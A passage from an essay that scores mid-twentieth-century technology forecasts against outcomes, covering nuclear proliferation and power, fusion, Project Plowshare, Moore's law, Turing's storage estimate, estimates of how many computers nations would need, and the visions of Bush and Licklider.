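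Kennedy expected six new nuclear powers by 1970 and there were two, so most of the gap had opened before the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force that year. The treaty more plausibly had some influence on undecided countries such as Sweden, which signed in 1968 and gave up its research on a bomb, than on Canada and Japan, which were already hostile to the bomb in 1962. Its later effect is hard to measure because countries chose whether to join. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed, and North Korea withdrew in 2003. This could mean that the treaty restrains its members, or that countries that want a bomb stay out or leave.

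American protection of allies is a rival explanation. In 1960 the US intelligence agencies forecast that West Germany, Japan and other allies would prefer American cooperation to bombs of their own as long as they trusted American guarantees. That forecast has held for more than sixty years. In the 1970s the United States also pressed Taiwan and South Korea to stop work that could have led to a bomb, and they might not have stopped without that pressure.

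No evidence can show that the original forecast was too high if every country that abstains counts as a policy success and every country that builds a bomb counts as proof of the danger. Pelopidas (2011), in *Oracles of Proliferation*, argues that American experts and officials shared a "proliferation paradigm", a view of the nuclear past and future that limited the policies they could imagine. Their forecasts rose sharply after single events. In 1966 the intelligence agencies had named four countries to watch. In 1975, a year after India's test, the CIA listed ten with both the potential and the incentive to build nuclear explosives. Of those ten, only Pakistan and South Africa built them.

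## Forecasts of cheap nuclear power, fusion and peaceful explosions

Forecasters of proliferation often assumed that a country able to build a bomb would build one. Many forecasters of civilian nuclear energy similarly assumed that people would buy what physics made possible. A kilogram of uranium-235 can release as much heat as nearly 3,000 tons of coal, so nuclear fuel costs little for the energy it contains. Several prominent people concluded that electricity would become almost free, and official planners later concluded that reactors would supply most of it.

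### "Too cheap to meter"

Lewis Strauss chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran both the American bomb program and civilian reactor research. In 1954 he told science writers that their children would enjoy "electrical energy too cheap to meter". He also expected famine to end and people to live far longer. He presented these predictions as his own views, remarking that "a serious governmental body ought not to indulge in predictions."

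Strauss almost certainly meant fission, though defenders of the nuclear industry have argued since at least 1980 that he meant fusion, the joining of light nuclei. The AEC's fusion research was still secret, so he could not have named it. *Too Cheap to Meter*, by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) historian Thomas Wellock, finds no support for the fusion claim in Strauss's papers. The speech dealt with fission, and so did the staff's suggestions for it. A few days later, radio reporters asked Strauss about the phrase and about commercial power from "atomic piles", meaning fission reactors. He repeated the forecast and said the day might be "close at hand". When he revealed the fusion program in August 1955, he called fusion power a "very" long-range prospect. Marvel and May's *Game Changers for Nuclear Energy* points out that the forecast would be hardly more accurate if he had meant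 fusion.

Strauss compared future electricity to household water, which many Americans then received without a meter. He did not quite say electricity would be free. He hoped to live to see unmetered electricity, but he died in 1974, and utilities still meter it. Adjusted for inflation, the average American price of electricity was only about a fifth lower in 2000 than in 1960, and nuclear power was not the main reason for the drop.

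Electric utilities spotted the mistake immediately. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called the idea "a myth" because fuel made up so little of a customer's bill. The trade magazine *Electrical World* called it a "delusion". Their objection is easy to express as a formula for the cost of a kilowatt-hour:

$$c = \frac{rK}{H} + F + M$$

Here $K$ is the cost of building a plant per kilowatt of capacity, $r$ is the share of that cost the owner pays each year in interest and repayment, and $H$ is the number of hours a year the plant runs at full power. $F$ is the cost of fuel and $M$ is the cost of operation and maintenance, both per kilowatt-hour.

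In the mid-1960s, European planners expected a large reactor to cost $150 per kilowatt, with yearly charges of 10 percent and 7,000 hours of operation a year. That gives a construction cost of about 2.1 mills (tenths of a cent) per kilowatt-hour. They added 1.7 mills for fuel and 0.65 for operation, for a total of 4.5. Free fuel would have reduced the total to 2.8 mills, not counting power lines and billing. Tripling the construction cost would have raised it from 4.5 to 8.8.

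William Laurence, the journalist who had expected the American bomb monopoly to last until about 1952, reported Strauss's forecast enthusiastically. He wrote that within a decade nuclear fuel would be so cheap that only hydroelectric power could compete. He was largely right about the fuel, but cheap fuel was not enough to make nuclear electricity cheap.

### Von Neumann's essay of 1955

Von Neumann (1955), a more careful writer, reached a similar conclusion in *Can we survive technology?*, which looked ahead to 1980 and appeared in *Fortune*. He declined to say firmly whether war would come by then, but he was bolder about energy and climate.

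Von Neumann reasonably expected a decade of serious industrial effort to improve reactors greatly, since they were already close to competing with coal and oil in the United States and most of the work on them had gone into making plutonium. He also thought engineers would gradually stop using nuclear heat to boil water and find a method better suited to the new fuel. He then jumped to the forecast that "a few decades hence energy may be free", with coal and oil serving mainly as raw materials for chemicals. Fabius Maximus' *One of humanity's greatest minds shows us the 21st century* (2018) reprints the passage and compares it to Strauss's forecast. Von Neumann did not estimate what the new kind of plant would cost, because nobody had designed one. In 2026 nuclear power stations still boil water, and coal, oil and gas still supply most of the world's energy.

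His argument about the weather was more detailed. The earth's temperature depends on how much sunlight it retains, and small causes can change that amount. For example, a thin layer of dark material spread over ice would make it absorb more sunlight and melt. He thought this would require an investment comparable to building a railway system. The main difficulty was predicting the effects, but he believed science was "rapidly approaching" the necessary knowledge. He therefore expected that people would "probably" intervene deliberately in the weather within a few decades, on a scale hard to imagine in 1955, and that they might weaken hurricanes.

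Von Neumann had good reason to be optimistic about prediction, since his group had produced the first computer weather forecasts in 1950. But in 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed that tiny errors in the starting data of even a simple model can grow until the forecast is useless. Meteorologists now think detailed forecasts are not possible much beyond two weeks ahead. The sensitivity that von Neumann hoped to use to control the weather also limits how well it can be predicted. This limit does not rule out changing the average climate, because the effect of reflecting more sunlight is easier to predict than the path of a storm.

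From 1962 to 1983, the United States tried to weaken hurricanes by seeding their clouds. It gave up partly because researchers could not distinguish the effects of seeding from natural changes. Rain-making continues, with modest local effects. Von Neumann's warning about "climatic warfare" proved more accurate. American aircraft seeded clouds over enemy supply routes in Southeast Asia from 1967 to 1972, and in 1977 governments signed a treaty against hostile uses of such methods.

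Admirers often cite the essay as an early warning about global warming. What von Neumann wrote was that carbon dioxide from coal and oil "may" already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit. That is an estimate of past warming, and he used it as evidence that people could influence the climate. A modern approximation lets us check it. If $S$ is the warming at the time a gradual rise in carbon dioxide has doubled its concentration, then a rise from $C_0$ to $C$ causes warming of about

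$$\Delta T = S \log_2\frac{C}{C_0}.$$

With $S = 1.8$ degrees Celsius and a rise from 280 to 314 parts per million by 1955, the result is 0.3 degrees Celsius, or about half a degree Fahrenheit. His figure was about double that, but he was right about the cause and direction of the change. The world has warmed by more than two degrees Fahrenheit since he wrote, in part because people kept burning the coal and oil that he expected nuclear energy to replace.

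| Von Neumann's claim | How he put it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Energy becomes free | "May", in a few decades | Wrong on date and scale |
| Engineers abandon the steam cycle | "Likely", gradually | Wrong so far |
| People control climate on a vast scale | "Probably", in a few decades | Wrong on date and scale; small local efforts only |
| Carbon dioxide has already warmed the world | "May", by 1 degree Fahrenheit | Right direction, about twice too much |

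### Official projections of nuclear capacity

In 1957, soon after the Suez crisis had interrupted Europe's oil supply, government planners proposed in *A target for Euratom* (Armand, Etzel and Giordani, 1957) that six Western European countries build 15,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by the end of 1967. The six countries had about 2,100 megawatts by then. According to *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986), cheap Middle Eastern oil had removed the urgency by 1960.

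In a 1962 report to President Kennedy on the long-term future of nuclear power, the AEC forecast 40,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity in the United States by 1980. It said reactors could generate up to two-thirds of the country's electricity by 2000, but cautioned that this was optimistic. The actual share was about 20 percent, according to *Nuclear Power Development* (Bodanski 2004).

The forecast for 1980 turned out well, but the commission later revised it. Resources, the magazine of an American research institute, noted in a 1967 review that the top of each forecast range tended to become the bottom of the next one. *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*, by Goodman and Krymm for the International Atomic Energy Agency, gives the later American figures and a world forecast. The last column of the table shows the forecast divided by the outcome, so 1 is perfect and 10 means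 ten times too high.

| Forecast made in | Place and year | Forecast (megawatts) | Outcome (megawatts) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Six Euratom countries, 1967 | 15,000 | 2,100 | 7 |
| 1962 | United States, 1980 | 40,000 | 52,000 | 0.8 |
| 1964 | United States, 1980 | 60,000 to 90,000 | 52,000 | 1.2 to 1.7 |
| 1966 | United States, 1980 | 80,000 to 110,000 | 52,000 | 1.5 to 2.1 |
| 1967 | United States, 1980 | 120,000 to 170,000 | 52,000 | 2.3 to 3.3 |
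| 1970 | United States, 1980 | 150,000 | 52,000 | 2.9 |
| 1974 | United States, 1980 | 102,000 | 52,000 | 2.0 |
| 1967 | European Economic Community, 2000 | 370,000 | 90,000 | 4.1 |
| December 1974 | United States, 2000 | 850,000 to 1,400,000 | 98,000 | 9 to 14 |
| 1975 | World, 2000 | 3,600,000 | 350,000 | 10 |
| Before March 1979 | United States, 2000 | 340,000 | 98,000 | 3.5 |

The forecasts for 1980 got worse as the date came closer, as the forecasts of the Soviet bomb had. The 1962 figure, made eighteen years ahead, was 23 percent too low. The 1970 figure was almost three times too high, and the 1974 figure, made only six years ahead, was still twice too high. Some of the early accuracy was luck, because the commission had not foreseen the rush of orders in the late 1960s or the cancellations that followed.

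In 1967, adding up the nuclear plants already operating, under construction or planned would have predicted 1980 capacity much better than the AEC did. *Resources* put that total at 58,400 megawatts in October 1967, only 12 percent more than the country had in 1980. The AEC's most likely figure was about 150,000 megawatts, because it assumed that utilities would keep ordering plants at a similar pace.

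The forecasts for 2000 fell as quickly as they had risen. Oak Ridge National Laboratory records that in 1975 the AEC's successor cut the low estimate from 850,000 megawatts to 625,000, and GAO, the auditing office of Congress, gives 340,000 as the government's expectation just before the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979. Marvel and May quote a forecast of 1,200,000, which they attribute to the Energy Information Administration. That agency was founded in 1977, when official forecasts were already far lower, so the figure probably comes from the AEC.

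The European forecast appears in Muehlhauser's list of predictions precise enough to check. In his paraphrase, installed power in the European Economic Community would grow a hundredfold, from 3,700 megawatts in 1970 to 370,000 in 2000. He doesn't use the word "nuclear", but the figures must refer to nuclear power, because the Community's six industrial countries needed far more than 3,700 megawatts in total. In 1967 they had about 4,300 megawatts of nuclear plants in operation or under construction.

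In 2000 the same six countries had about 90,000 megawatts, of which France had 63,000. Including the nine countries that had joined by then raises the total to about 120,000 and lowers the ratio of forecast to actual capacity from 4.1 to 3. The forecast required growth of 16.6 percent a year for thirty years, and the six countries achieved about 11 percent. An error of five or six percentage points a year would have been easy to miss at first, but over three decades it compounded to a factor of four.

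### Why the projections failed

Electricity demand grew more slowly than expected, which explains a large part of the error. Goodman and Krymm describe a "firm belief" before 1973 that electricity use would keep growing by 7 or 8 percent a year for the rest of the century. At 7 percent, American generation would have grown almost sixfold between 1974 and 2000, but it only doubled. A planner who assumed that rate would have forecast nearly three times too much nuclear capacity, even after predicting nuclear power's share perfectly. The AEC's December 1974 range was 9 to 14 times too high, so other causes account for the remaining factor of three to five.

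Even in France, where a government strongly committed to nuclear power built reactors quickly and could better control costs and opposition, planners overestimated demand for electricity. According to Global Chance, a French group critical of nuclear policy, planners in 1973 forecast demand of 750 terawatt-hours in 2000, but the actual figure was about 430. Later planners still projected 158,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity for 2000, two and a half times what France built.

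Construction costs did the most to reduce nuclear power's share in the United States. In 1963 General Electric agreed to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed price, and utilities soon bought eight more such "turnkey" plants. The manufacturer was losing money on them, but the orders seemed to confirm the AEC's forecast that nuclear power would become competitive by 1968 in areas with expensive fuel. Within four years utilities had ordered 75 large plants, many of them on ordinary contracts that made the buyer pay for overruns. The Congressional Budget Office later calculated that 75 reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 cost on average about three times their original estimates, even without interest.

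One reason was that utilities scaled up before they had experience. By 1967 they were ordering reactors of 800 to 1,100 megawatts, while the largest newly built plants produced about 450 to 575 megawatts. Holl and colleagues write that most of the designs therefore relied on extrapolation about safety and reliability.

Regulation also raised costs, though its effect is hard to separate from that of this inexperience. In 1971 a court ruled in the Calvert Cliffs case that the AEC had to consider all of a plant's environmental effects, not just radiation. Holl and colleagues call the ruling a major cause of licensing delays and higher costs, but not the only one. That year, experiments also suggested that emergency cooling systems might not work as designed, which led to new rules and a year and a half of hearings. Some of the expense came from fixing problems the original estimates had overlooked.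 Construction costs also rose in France, where designs were standardized and lawsuits rare, so American regulation can't fully explain the increase.

Accidents came too late to have caused the American collapse. Utilities deferred about half of all nuclear projects in the second half of 1974, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. It quotes a government report that attributes the deferrals to poor finances and lower forecasts of demand. Utilities eventually canceled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978. Three Mile Island made matters worse for plants already under construction. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 had a clearer effect in Italy, which voted against nuclear power the next year and closed its reactors.

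In 1966 the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public utility, estimated that nuclear electricity would cost 2.4 mills and coal 2.9, but a year later it called the comparison "about a standoff". The 1973 oil shock then seemed to give nuclear power a clear advantage. Goodman and Krymm put fuel costs at no more than 4 mills for a reactor and 16 for an oil-fired plant, and calculated that the savings would cover the extra cost of building a reactor within three or four years. But expensive oil also slowed the growth of demand, and high interest rates and inflation hurt reactors most because their owners had to borrow so much before selling any electricity. Goodman and Krymm listed most of these obstacles, along with public opposition, but their forecast was still ten times too high.

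Analysts disagree on emphasis more than on the facts. The historians Holl and colleagues stress licensing, safety and cost. Craig, Gadgil and Jonathan Koomey studied long-term forecasts of all American energy use, most of which were also too high, so they give more weight to demand. Koomey told Berkeley Lab that forecasters were too sure of their numbers and did not foresee how much more efficiently the economy would use energy after the oil shocks. Marvel and May also blame surprises outside the models. Their explanation fits the oil shock well, but construction costs were less of a surprise, since people had raised doubts about them before most of the plants were built.

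*Resources* warned in its 1967 review that nobody had enough experience to confirm the projected costs and that manufacturers seemed to be selling below cost. It also reported that a Soviet deputy prime minister had said his country would build no more nuclear power stations because they could not compete, but the country went on to build dozens. In 1962 Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, had objected that the Atomic Energy Commission did not consider nuclear power alongside other energy sources. The cover letter of the commission's *Civilian Nuclear Power* (1962) concedes part of this, saying that the commission had not assessed how research might make other energy sources cheaper. Philip Sporn, an influential utility executive, thought the commission was in too much of a hurry to develop breeder reactors, which make more fuel than they use. These critics seldom gave numbers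 of their own, so we cannot compare their accuracy with the planners', but they correctly identified weak assumptions.

### Homi Bhabha and controlled fusion

In August 1955, the same month Strauss called fusion power a very distant prospect, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha opened a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva. He predicted that within two decades someone would find a way to release fusion energy "in a controlled manner", and that this would solve the world's energy problems forever because the oceans contain so much heavy hydrogen.

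Bhabha argued that the hydrogen bomb had shown that fusion worked and that no known law of physics ruled out controlled fusion. He admitted that the technical problems were formidable, but pointed out that Fermi had started the first fission reactor less than fifteen years earlier. The comparison was weak because fission is much easier to sustain in a reactor. Neutrons have no electric charge, so they can enter a uranium nucleus even at room temperature, and a fission reactor needs only enough suitable material in the right arrangement. Hydrogen nuclei repel each other, so a fusion reactor has to heat its fuel to over 100 million degrees and keep the heat from escaping.

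The British engineer John Lawson worked out the requirement in 1955. For the easiest fuel, a mixture of two heavy forms of hydrogen, the density of nuclei $n$ and the time $\tau$ for which the fuel holds its heat must satisfy roughly

$$n\tau \gtrsim 10^{20}\ \text{seconds per cubic meter}.$$

Physicists therefore knew the target, but they could not calculate how quickly hot gas would leak out of a magnetic field, and it leaked much faster than they had hoped. In January 1958 John Cockcroft, who directed Britain's atomic research center, said he was 90 percent certain that the ZETA machine had produced true thermonuclear fusion. His colleagues withdrew the claim within months. His statement therefore has a Brier score of 0.81, the same as Fermi's ten percent estimate.

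The score for Bhabha's forecast depends on what he meant by releasing fusion energy. Physicists at Los Alamos produced a little controlled fusion in 1958, which gives a timing ratio of 0.15. In December 2022 an American laboratory fired lasers carrying 2.05 megajoules at a fuel capsule and got 3.15 megajoules back, which gives a ratio of 3.4, but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid. Since Bhabha said his method would solve the world's energy problems, the fairest test is a working power source. No fusion plant was supplying electricity to a grid in 2026, so the ratio is at least 3.5. ITER, a large international experiment under construction in France, plans to start research in 2034 and to use the full fuel mixture from 2039. Several private companies have announced earlier dates for power plants. Strauss's forecast about fusion was better than Bhabha's.

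### Digging with nuclear explosives

In 1957 the AEC started Project Plowshare, a program to use nuclear explosions for civil engineering. Edward Teller was its best-known advocate. He and his colleagues proposed blasting out harbors and canals, breaking up ore and freeing natural gas from dense rock.

As with electricity, they reasoned from the low cost of nuclear energy. In 1964 the AEC published projected prices of $350,000 for a 10-kiloton explosive and $600,000 for a 2-megaton one, or $35 and 30 cents per ton of TNT equivalent. Hardly any explosive was cheaper for very large excavations, but these prices did not include evacuating people, monitoring fallout or persuading the public to accept the project.

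The physics of nuclear excavation was sound. In July 1962 the 104-kiloton Sedan test in Nevada moved about 12 million tons of earth and left a crater 390 meters wide and nearly 100 meters deep. It also spread fallout over several states. Inupiat villagers and biologists whom the AEC itself had hired opposed Project Chariot, a plan for an Alaskan harbor that had no obvious customers, and the commission shelved it in 1962. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 then prohibited explosions that sent radioactive debris across a border, which made it hard to dig a canal through Central America with nuclear explosives. In 1970 a presidential commission studying a new canal there recommended conventional excavation.

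Three underground explosions between 1967 and 1973 released natural gas in New Mexico and Colorado. The gas was slightly radioactive, and no company sold it to the public. In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed nuclear excavation among likely innovations, a forecast that later judges rated poorly. The United States ended Plowshare in 1977 after 27 tests, none of which led to commercial use.

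The Soviet Union went further than Plowshare, carrying out more than 100 peaceful nuclear explosions between 1965 and 1988. It used them to map deep rock layers, create underground storage and put out runaway gas-well fires that other methods had failed to extinguish. Some of Plowshare's technical claims were therefore correct. But Soviet engineers also abandoned a plan to use nuclear explosives to dig a canal between two northern rivers after a trial in 1971.

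## Forecasts of computer hardware and what people would do with it

Nuclear electricity stayed expensive because construction made up so much of its cost. Electronic components became cheaper every year, and the most famous successful forecast of the period was about how far their cost would fall. Forecasters were less accurate about how many computers a country would need.

### Moore's five points

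In 1965 Gordon Moore directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor, which made integrated circuits, or chips. A chip combines transistors and other components on one piece of silicon. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) forecast that the most economical chip would hold 65,000 components by 1975, up from about 50 in 1965.

He started from cost. Making and packaging a simple chip costs about the same however many components it holds, so adding more makes each one cheaper. But each added component is also another chance of a fault, and a single fault can ruin the chip. A simple model, which Moore did not use, shows how the two effects balance. If a chip costs $K$ to make and each of its $n$ components has a small chance $d$ of being faulty, a share of about $e^{-dn}$ of the chips will work, and each working component costs

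$$c(n) = \frac{K}{n\,e^{-dn}}.$$

This cost is lowest when $n = 1/d$. In this model, if the best size is 50 components, there is one fault in every 50 components, and 65,000 components would be economical only after engineers had cut faults to one in 65,000. Moore was therefore forecasting how quickly manufacturing would improve.

He then plotted the best size for each year and found that it had roughly doubled annually. He did not name the chips, but EEJournal's *Moore's Law and the Seven Devices* reports that David Laws, a curator at the Computer History Museum, later identified them. The last two rows of the table show chips that Fairchild made after Moore's article.

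| Year | Fairchild device | Components | Doubling every year from 1959 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Single transistor | 1 | 1 |
| 1962 | Logic gate | 7 | 8 |
| 1963 | Half-shift register | 18 | 16 |
| 1964 | Flip-flop | 34 | 32 |
| 1965 | Decade counter | 58 | 64 |
| 1966 | Shift register | 125 | 128 |
| 1967 | Gate array | About 264 | 256 |

Ten more doublings give a forecast of $64 \times 2^{10} = 65{,}536$ for 1975. The chips of 1966 and 1967 fit the line very closely, but a colleague of Moore's picked them to illustrate the trend for a talk, which weakens them as evidence.

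Five data points are very few for a ten-year forecast. Extending only the growth from 1964 to 1965 would have given about 12,000 components in 1975, while extending only the growth from 1962 to 1963 would have given about 730,000. Moore's article contains a second forecast that does not quite match the first. From his cost curves, he expected that in 1970 the cost per component would be lowest in circuits with about 1,000 components, at a tenth of the 1965 cost, while annual doubling gives about 2,000 components.

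Moore's extrapolation was more than a guess because he checked whether anything would stop it before 1975. Fairchild could already place components two-thousandths of an inch apart, which allows 250,000 per square inch, so 65,000 would fit in about a quarter of a square inch. Wafers, the silicon slices on which manufacturers make chips, were already an inch or more across. Physical laws limit the yield of many chemical reactions, but he knew of none that limited the share of chips that worked. He also argued that heat would not be a problem, because a flat chip has a cooling surface close to every component. The planners who projected nuclear capacity also assumed that a growth rate would continue, but theirs depended on what customers would buy and what construction would cost, which nobody could check by physical measurement.

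Moore later estimated that the largest chips had gone through about nine doublings by 1975, instead of the ten he had forecast. That is about 32,000 components, or half the forecast, and a timing ratio of about 1.1. Ordinary products fell further short. Intel's 8080 processor of 1974 had about 5,000 transistors. Moore's forecast was for the chip size with the lowest cost per component rather than the largest size, and that figure is now hard to establish.

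### The revision of 1975 and the trend since

In 1975 Moore, by then at Intel, changed the doubling time to two years, according to the Computer History Museum. He thought designers had used up most of the easy ways to pack components more tightly. What people now call Moore's law is mostly this later forecast. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and doubling that every two years gives about 220 billion in 2024, when Nvidia announced its Blackwell processor with 208 billion. Annual doubling from 65,000 in 1975 would have given more than a hundred million times as many.

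Blackwell is two pieces of silicon joined together, so a single piece is about one doubling behind the trend. Nvidia's 2026 Rubin processor, also made of two pieces, has 336 billion transistors, while the trend gives about 440 billion. Moore's original argument about cost has held up less well. By some industry estimates, the cost per transistor for the most advanced chips stopped falling after about 2012. Moore had also written that smaller components could run faster without using more power per unit of area, which stopped being true around 2005.

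The trend lasted partly because the industry adopted it as a goal. According to the museum, the forecast began as a way to interest customers in more complex Fairchild chips and later became a guiding principle for the whole industry. Companies that expected their rivals to double the number of transistors on a chip in two years planned to do the same. The growth after 1975 is therefore good evidence that such growth was possible, but weaker evidence that an outsider could have foreseen it.

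### Turing's billion digits

Turing had made a longer-range forecast from less evidence. In a 1950 paper on whether machines can think, he predicted that in about fifty years computers would have a storage capacity of about $10^9$ binary digits (125 megabytes), enough to do well at his imitation game. The Manchester computer he was using held about 165,000, so he expected storage to grow about 6,000-fold, doubling about every four years.

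Whether he was right about the date depends on which storage counts. A typical new home computer in 2000 had 64 or 128 megabytes of working memory, which is close to his figure. But his figure for the Manchester machine included its magnetic drum, a slower store like a modern disk. If disks count, a large IBM installation with a full set of disk drives passed $10^9$ digits in the second half of the 1960s. The timing ratio is about 1 for a home computer's working memory and about 0.3 for a large computer with its disks.

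Turing estimated how much storage the task needed, partly by guessing how much the brain stores, and judged that engineers could supply it. He did not extrapolate from a trend, because in 1950 there hardly was one. He thought a storage capacity of $10^7$ digits was already practicable with the methods of the time, so his hardware forecast was cautious. His forecast about the programs has to be scored separately.

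### How many computers a country would need

Douglas Hartree, a British physicist, had programmed ENIAC in 1946 and was one of the best-informed people in the world about computers. He is now remembered mainly for saying that Britain needed three or four of them. According to the LEO Computers Society's *Douglas Hartree*, he made the remark in 1950, listing the machines at Cambridge, Manchester and the National Physical Laboratory and adding that there "ought to be one in Scotland". In another version, he said that three machines could do all the calculations the country would ever need, and that nobody else would be able to afford one.

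The second version comes from Vivian Bowden, who published it in 1970, about twenty years after the conversation. According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Bertram Vivian Bowden*, he was trying to sell computers for the electronics company Ferranti at the time of the conversation, and claimed to be the first computer salesman in the world. His job gave him a reason to remember the remark, and perhaps to embellish it. If Hartree did say it, his forecast was soon out of date. The catering company J. Lyons was using its own computer, LEO, in 1951, and the Ministry of Supply ordered two computers from Ferranti in 1952.

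In 1946 Hartree said the implications of computers were "so vast that we cannot conceive how they will affect our civilisation", according to the Computer Conservation Society's *Computer Resurrection* (2009). He expected computers to help with economic, medical and social problems that were then too laborious to study. When Charles Darwin, the naturalist's grandson and head of the National Physical Laboratory, opposed a grant for the Manchester machine because he thought one national computer would be enough, Hartree supported the grant and won. He also invited Lyons to Cambridge and helped the company get started with computing. He was right about the direction and importance of the change, but he greatly underestimated the number of computers.

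Writers also credit Howard Aiken, who designed an early automatic calculator at Harvard, with saying that anything from two to a dozen machines would serve the United States or the world. Cohen (1998), in *Howard Aiken on the number of computers needed for the nation*, found documents showing that Aiken did once say one or two would be enough, but for one special kind of use. Still, low estimates were common. Business Week reported in 1963 that the prevailing opinion in 1950 had been that eight or ten computers would be enough, according to History of Computer Communications.

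Thomas Watson probably never made the famous 1943 estimate of "maybe five computers." Gizmodo's *7 Famous Quotes About the Future That Are Actually Fake* finds no evidence for it, and Watson's biographer searched his speeches and papers without success. A German magazine attributed a similar estimate to him in 1965 but did not date it to 1943. The story may come from 1953, when his son told IBM's stockholders that the company had taken the plans for its 701 computer to about 20 possible customers, expecting five orders, and came back with 18. If Watson had made the forecast in 1943, it would have been roughly right for about ten years.

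A better documented error by IBM gets much less attention. Although IBM knew the customers best, it underestimated demand for its 650 computer, which rented for less than $4,000 a month, by a factor of nearly 40. It forecast sales of 50 and built nearly 2,000, according to the Computer History Museum.

### Von Neumann on the limits of computing

Von Neumann supposedly said in 1949 that computers had reached their limits, though the remark included its own caveat. He may never have said it. Neither Gizmodo nor TechRadar gives an original source, and the remark is not among the 22 quotations in Today in Science History's *John von Neumann Quotes*. The remark's phrase "computer technology" would also have been unusual in 1949.

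A paper that von Neumann certainly gave that December argues almost the opposite. Ptak (2011) reprints it in *History of the Future*. Some people feared that very fast computers would run out of work, because programmers could not prepare problems as fast as the machines solved them. Von Neumann replied that scientists had always chosen problems to suit their machines. With a faster machine they would choose bigger problems, until the solving time was again reasonable compared with the preparation time. He expected a year or two of inefficient use while people found the right problems. His candidates already included three-dimensional turbulence, shock waves, and statistical methods that follow large numbers of random cases.

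This forecast was right, and scientists still use each faster machine for larger problems. But all his examples came from physics and its mathematics. He also thought that only large problems justified fast computers, and that small problems would be a sideline, which people would run on big machines only because slower ones were not worth building. Within two decades companies were selling thousands of small computers for small problems, and most computers today are used mainly for work he would have considered small.

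### Counting only existing uses

Darwin and Hartree both seem to have divided the amount of calculation the country needed by what one machine could do. If people want $W$ calculations a year and a machine performs $C$, the number of machines is $N = W/C$. The arithmetic is correct, but $W$ is not fixed. Suppose a machine's price stays the same while its speed rises. Each calculation becomes cheaper, and people want more of them. If $W$ grows in proportion to $C^{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly demand responds, then

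$$N \propto C^{\varepsilon - 1}.$$

Darwin assumed an $\varepsilon$ of 0, which means that demand does not respond at all, so if machines become a thousand times faster, a thousandth as many are enough. Von Neumann's argument amounts to an $\varepsilon$ of 1, because the work grows as fast as the speed, so the machines stay busy but their number does not change. The number of American computers rose about thirtyfold between 1955 and 1961 while the machines got faster, which requires an $\varepsilon$ above 1. The formula leaves out the falling price of the machines themselves, which also added customers.

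The larger omission from the forecasts was work that nobody thought of as calculation. Lyons wanted a computer for its accounts. Watson Jr. wrote that his father at first expected computers to have no effect on IBM's business, because he thought they and punch-card machines belonged in "totally separate realms". Yet the punch cards held payrolls, invoices and stock records, and processing these became one of the main uses of commercial computers.

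The low estimates were more reasonable in 1950 than they look now. IBM's 701 rented for $12,000 to $18,000 a month, most people assumed that only mathematicians could operate a computer, and Bowden recalled when Ferranti seemed likely to spend more time mending the machines than using them. An estimate of four might have been about right for Britain if computers had stayed like that. Hartree's mistake, if Bowden reported him correctly, was to extend his estimate to the indefinite future by saying "ever".

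### The memex and man-computer symbiosis

Other forecasters started from what people would want to do and did not estimate the number of machines. Bush published *As We May Think* in *The Atlantic Monthly* in July 1945, while he was directing American wartime research. He argued that scientists were publishing far more than anyone could find or read, and that library indexes did not match the way the mind jumps from one idea to another. He proposed a desk called the memex, in which a person would keep books, letters and notes on microfilm and view them on screens. Users could link any two items, build long trails of linked documents, and give a friend a copy of a trail. He also expected encyclopedias with such trails already built in.

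Bush was right about what people would do with computers, though they use trails less than he hoped. Page authors make most links on the web, whereas Bush expected memex users to make their own. He was wrong about almost all of the machinery. He had worked on a microfilm selector at MIT before the war, and the memex was an improved version of the technology he knew. But he correctly predicted that calculating machines would be electrical and at least 100 times faster than those of 1945. ENIAC soon exceeded that figure by a factor of ten.

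In 1957 J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist who moved into computing, recorded how he spent his working time. He found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think, by finding information, plotting graphs and converting figures into comparable form. A computer could do most of that work. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) he forecast a partnership in which people would set the goals and judge the results, the machine would do the routine work in between, and each would respond to the other in real time.

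| Forecast | What people would do | How the machinery would work |
|---|---|---|
| Bush, 1945: personal library | Right: linked documents on a screen | Wrong: microfilm, photocells and levers |
| Licklider, 1960: interactive computing | Right: people and computers working together in real time | Right for about twenty years: many users sharing one large machine |
| Licklider, 1960: "thinking centers" joined in a network, in 10 or 15 years | Right: remote use of libraries and programs | Partly right: fast lines between computers, but most users also had their own |
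| Licklider, 1960: computers that recognize 2,000 spoken words, which some organizations would attempt in 5 years | Right, much later | Wrong on date: a leading system in 1976 managed about 1,000 |

Licklider and Moore both missed how cheap computers would become. Licklider wanted users to share the cost of a giant memory. Even Moore hedged in 1965, when he forecast home computers "or at least terminals connected to a central computer". He gave no date for home computers, which went on sale in large numbers in 1977.

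Licklider based his dates on an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. In the passage Muehlhauser quotes, he wrote that this left "say, five years to develop man-computer symbiosis and 15 years to use it", but added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". Five years was about right for prototypes. By 1963, researchers at MIT could draw on a screen with a light pen, and several people could use one computer at the same time. If the forecast meant ordinary office use, which spread only after IBM released its personal computer in 1981, the timing ratio is over 4.

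Licklider's 15 years turned out to be about 60, since machines working alone did not do much of this kind of thinking until the 2020s. That is four times his central figure but well within his range of 10 to 500 years, which was so wide that it could hardly fail and gave planners almost no help with the date. He said, however, that his argument for building interactive computers held whether people would have 10 years to use them or 500.

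Licklider also helped his forecast come true. From 1962 he ran a Pentagon office that paid for much of the early work on interactive computing. Bush's influence was less direct. Douglas Engelbart, who demonstrated linked documents and the computer mouse in 1968, had read the memex article as a young navy technician and later credited it as an influence. Both forecasts were therefore accurate partly because the forecasters persuaded or funded people who built the technology.

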